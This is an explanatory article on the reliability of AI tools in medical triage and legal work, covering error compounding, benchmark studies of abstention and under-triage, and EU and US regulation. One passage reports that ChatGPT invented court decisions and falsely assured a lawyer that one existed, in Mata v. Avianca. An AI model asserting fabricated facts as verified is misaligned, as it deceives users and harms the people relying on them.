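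*Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model* shows how rare the worst errors can be. The model ranked the urgency of children's emergency visits on a five-level Korean scale. In a test set of 14,832 visits, it put four of the most critical patients in the second-lowest category. Three were toddlers whose recorded vital signs looked stable. The fourth was an 18-year-old whose notes included "DI", an abbreviation for drug ingestion that the model interpreted as diarrhea. A random sample of 1,000 of those visits would have had a 76% chance of missing all four.

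### Many steps, one result

A system that reads a patient's record, orders tests, checks for drug interactions and drafts a prescription may take 50 steps. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, all 50 succeed with probability

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

To get the whole task right 99% of the time, each step would have to be about 99.98% reliable.

If errors are dependent, the share of patients who get no wrong steps could be anywhere between 50% and 99%. It is 99% if errors always occur together, so that 1% of patients get all 50 steps wrong and everyone else gets none wrong. It is 50% if no patient gets more than one error. Dependence between errors can therefore make a long task more reliable, although it also makes a test of that task less informative.

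But 61% is often the right figure even when one mistake leads to others. If a developer measured the 99% accuracy on steps whose inputs were correct, the chance of completing all 50 steps without a mistake is still 0.99^50, because later mistakes can only follow a first one.

Checking each step helps if the checker catches errors the model misses. A checker that catches and corrects 90% of errors raises the success rate to 95%, while one that shares the model's blind spots and catches and corrects only half raises it to 78%.

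Most uncertainty measures score a single answer, so they don't capture how errors build up across steps, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey. They describe two methods that track uncertainty through a task. SAUP scores every step and gives more weight to the pivotal ones, while UProp separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty carried over from earlier steps. When several AI agents work together, one may also treat another's doubtful guess as a fact, and the doubt is then no longer recorded.

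### When nobody learns the right answer

Recalibrating confidence, learning when to defer and updating a conformal cut-off all require the right answers to past cases, which courts often can't supply. If a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial. An appeal court reviews only the rulings that someone contests, and if it upholds a judge's reading of a disputed contract, that reading may still be wrong.

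Some legal errors are easy to check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a man suing an airline filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it replied that it was and that he could find it in the main legal databases. The airline's lawyers and the judge could not find it, and the federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

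Searching a legal database takes a minute and provides independent evidence of whether a cited case exists, which a second answer from ChatGPT could not. The search might not reveal that a real decision was cited for a point it doesn't support, and it can't determine whether a legal argument should have succeeded.

In medicine, treatment changes the outcome that would have tested the prediction. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of a serious infection without treatment. Doctors give them all a drug that prevents two thirds of the infections, so 100 patients fall ill instead of 300. The recorded rate is then 10%, and the model seems to overestimate the risk. If the hospital recalibrates the 30% to 10% and treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, the next 1,000 such patients go untreated and 300 of them fall ill.

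A hospital can avoid this mistake by recording who received treatment and estimating what would have happened to them without it. The estimate is most reliable when it comes from a randomized trial, but randomizing treatment is often unethical for patients at high risk.

Clinics may also lose track of what patients do after a tool advises them. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 53% of patients whom a tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. The figure doesn't show whether they ignored the advice, went elsewhere or didn't need emergency care. That study gave no rate of under-triage, which means directing patients to less urgent care than they need. In the studies that did, the rate ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the lowest figure may reflect a definition that counted only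 harmful cases.

### When patients and models change

Chen and colleagues' conformal filter missed its target when new cases weren't exchangeable with the old ones, and a conventional risk model used in a hospital had a similar problem. Epic, a medical-records software company, had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 and poor calibration across about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

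Differences between the patients probably explain only part of that gap, because Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic. A hospital's own test therefore has to use the hospital's definition of the outcome as well as its patients.

A model can change without notice. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots through their public websites. They could see each product's name but not its exact version, hidden instructions or settings, any of which the provider could have changed. When they repeated every question about ten days later, the two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. The other answers may have differed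 because of random sampling or an unseen update, but the researchers couldn't tell which.

A hospital can reduce this risk by contracting for a fixed model version, rerunning a set of test cases every week and recalibrating before it accepts an update. These steps don't help if new patients differ from the test cases.

### Do medical models abstain when a key fact is missing?

Exam questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, but patients leave things out. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built the MedAbstain benchmark around this difference. It has 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question comes in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with the most informative fact removed, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1 mini chose and removed the facts.

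The researchers tested open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families, along with four GPT models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives results for five of these models on AMBOSS when they were allowed to abstain and prompted to reason step by step. Each cell shows the share of questions answered correctly, then the share on which the model abstained.

| Model | Full question | Key fact removed |
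|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% / 0% | 65% / 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% / 1% | 45% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 43% / 15% | 32% / 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% / 56% | 15% / 66% |

GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 18% on complete cases to 35% on incomplete ones, yet it never abstained. The other three GPT models also never abstained on AMBOSS. If a hospital had measured accuracy on complete cases and then used the model on incomplete ones, the model's choices would not have alerted staff to the higher error rate.

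Qwen2.5 7B abstained often, but this cut its correct answers by nearly half. Without the option to abstain, it got 46% of the full questions right and 54% wrong. With the option, it got 25% right and 19% wrong.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that giving a model the option to abstain raises its uncertainty far more than removing information does. They base this partly on the size of conformal prediction sets, which can grow simply because there is another option to include. For GPT-4.1 nano with the step-by-step prompt, the average set grew from 5.71 options to 6.71, an increase of exactly one. The prompts also instructed models to select the correct answer but didn't explain when to abstain, so clearer instructions might have produced more caution.

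In a small human check, annotators judged that abstaining was appropriate for 38 of 49 questions with a fact removed. The Qwen models they examined abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 others where it wasn't needed.

### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended care that was not urgent enough. They wrote 30 patient scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, and varied the patient's race, sex, access to care and whether someone had played the symptoms down or raised a false alarm. In each of the 960 responses, the chatbot had to choose between staying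 at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

The 52% comes from 33 of 64 responses, and those 64 cover only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Each illness had two written cases, with 16 variants of each case. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. Answers to variants of the same case were very similar, with a correlation of about 0.6 by a standard estimate. The 64 responses therefore carry about as much information as six independent ones, far too little to estimate a rate for emergencies in general. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the chatbot did not under-triage in any of its 128 responses.

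In one asthma answer, the chatbot called the patient's raised carbon dioxide an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. Its crisis banner for suicidal patients was also erratic, so a hospital can't rely on it. For a patient who had thought of taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal ones, even though the results were irrelevant.

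Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the original cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the exact original prompt, which required a letter from A to D and ruled out clarifying questions. They also rewrote the cases as a patient might and had the models reply either freely or with a single letter. Two language-model judges converted the free replies to letters. The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency department for each case, with a range where the judges disagreed.

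| Case | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, free reply | Six models, patient's wording and one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

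The six models' under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when they replied freely and 21% when they answered with a single letter. The judges classified every miss in the free replies as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the text typically told the patient to be seen the same day. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free replies made the next step conditional, for example on a glucose reading. A single-message test scores such a reply before the patient can supply that information.

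The reply undermines 52% as an estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. In the asthma case for which results are available, the six other models chose the emergency department every time under the same prompt, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 responses. The comparison is imperfect because the six models saw only one of the 16 variants. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, and they note that a physician who audited some of the replies didn't share the original study's judgment that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

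In July 2026, Xiao and colleagues ran tests with freely worded answers and a wider range of emergencies. Of 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These rates are imprecise because the sample is small. ChatGPT-5.5's 4 errors in 50 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 19%.

All of these tests give the model a competent description of the problem. In *Please don't trust your chatbot for medical advice*, Marcus cites a randomized study in which members of the public used language models to identify a condition and decide what to do. They identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Marcus is a longtime critic of these models, but his explanation is plausible: patients don't know which details to give, and the models often don't prompt for them.

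### What the law requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies several of these uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, credit scoring, and tools that help judges research and interpret the law. A chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft a brief is generally not classified as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy level and the metric used to measure it.

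Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A hospital that assigns a doctor to approve hundreds of answers an hour might formally meet these requirements while leaving the doctor no time for a real review.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as triage and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

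The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device largely by its intended use. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026.

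A developer's description of its product therefore matters. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment." Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that millions of people use such products for triage despite disclaimers, and suggest that regulators may need to evaluate these products before release, as they do medical devices.

For AI that does count as a medical device, draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends reporting test results with confidence intervals and broken down by patient group. A confidence interval gives a range for the model's average accuracy, such as 90% to 94%, but a doctor can't use it to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Developers also don't have to follow FDA guidance.

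Neither the EU's accuracy and oversight articles nor this US guidance sets a general requirement for a calibrated confidence figure with each answer, so a hospital that needs one has to make it a condition of purchase.
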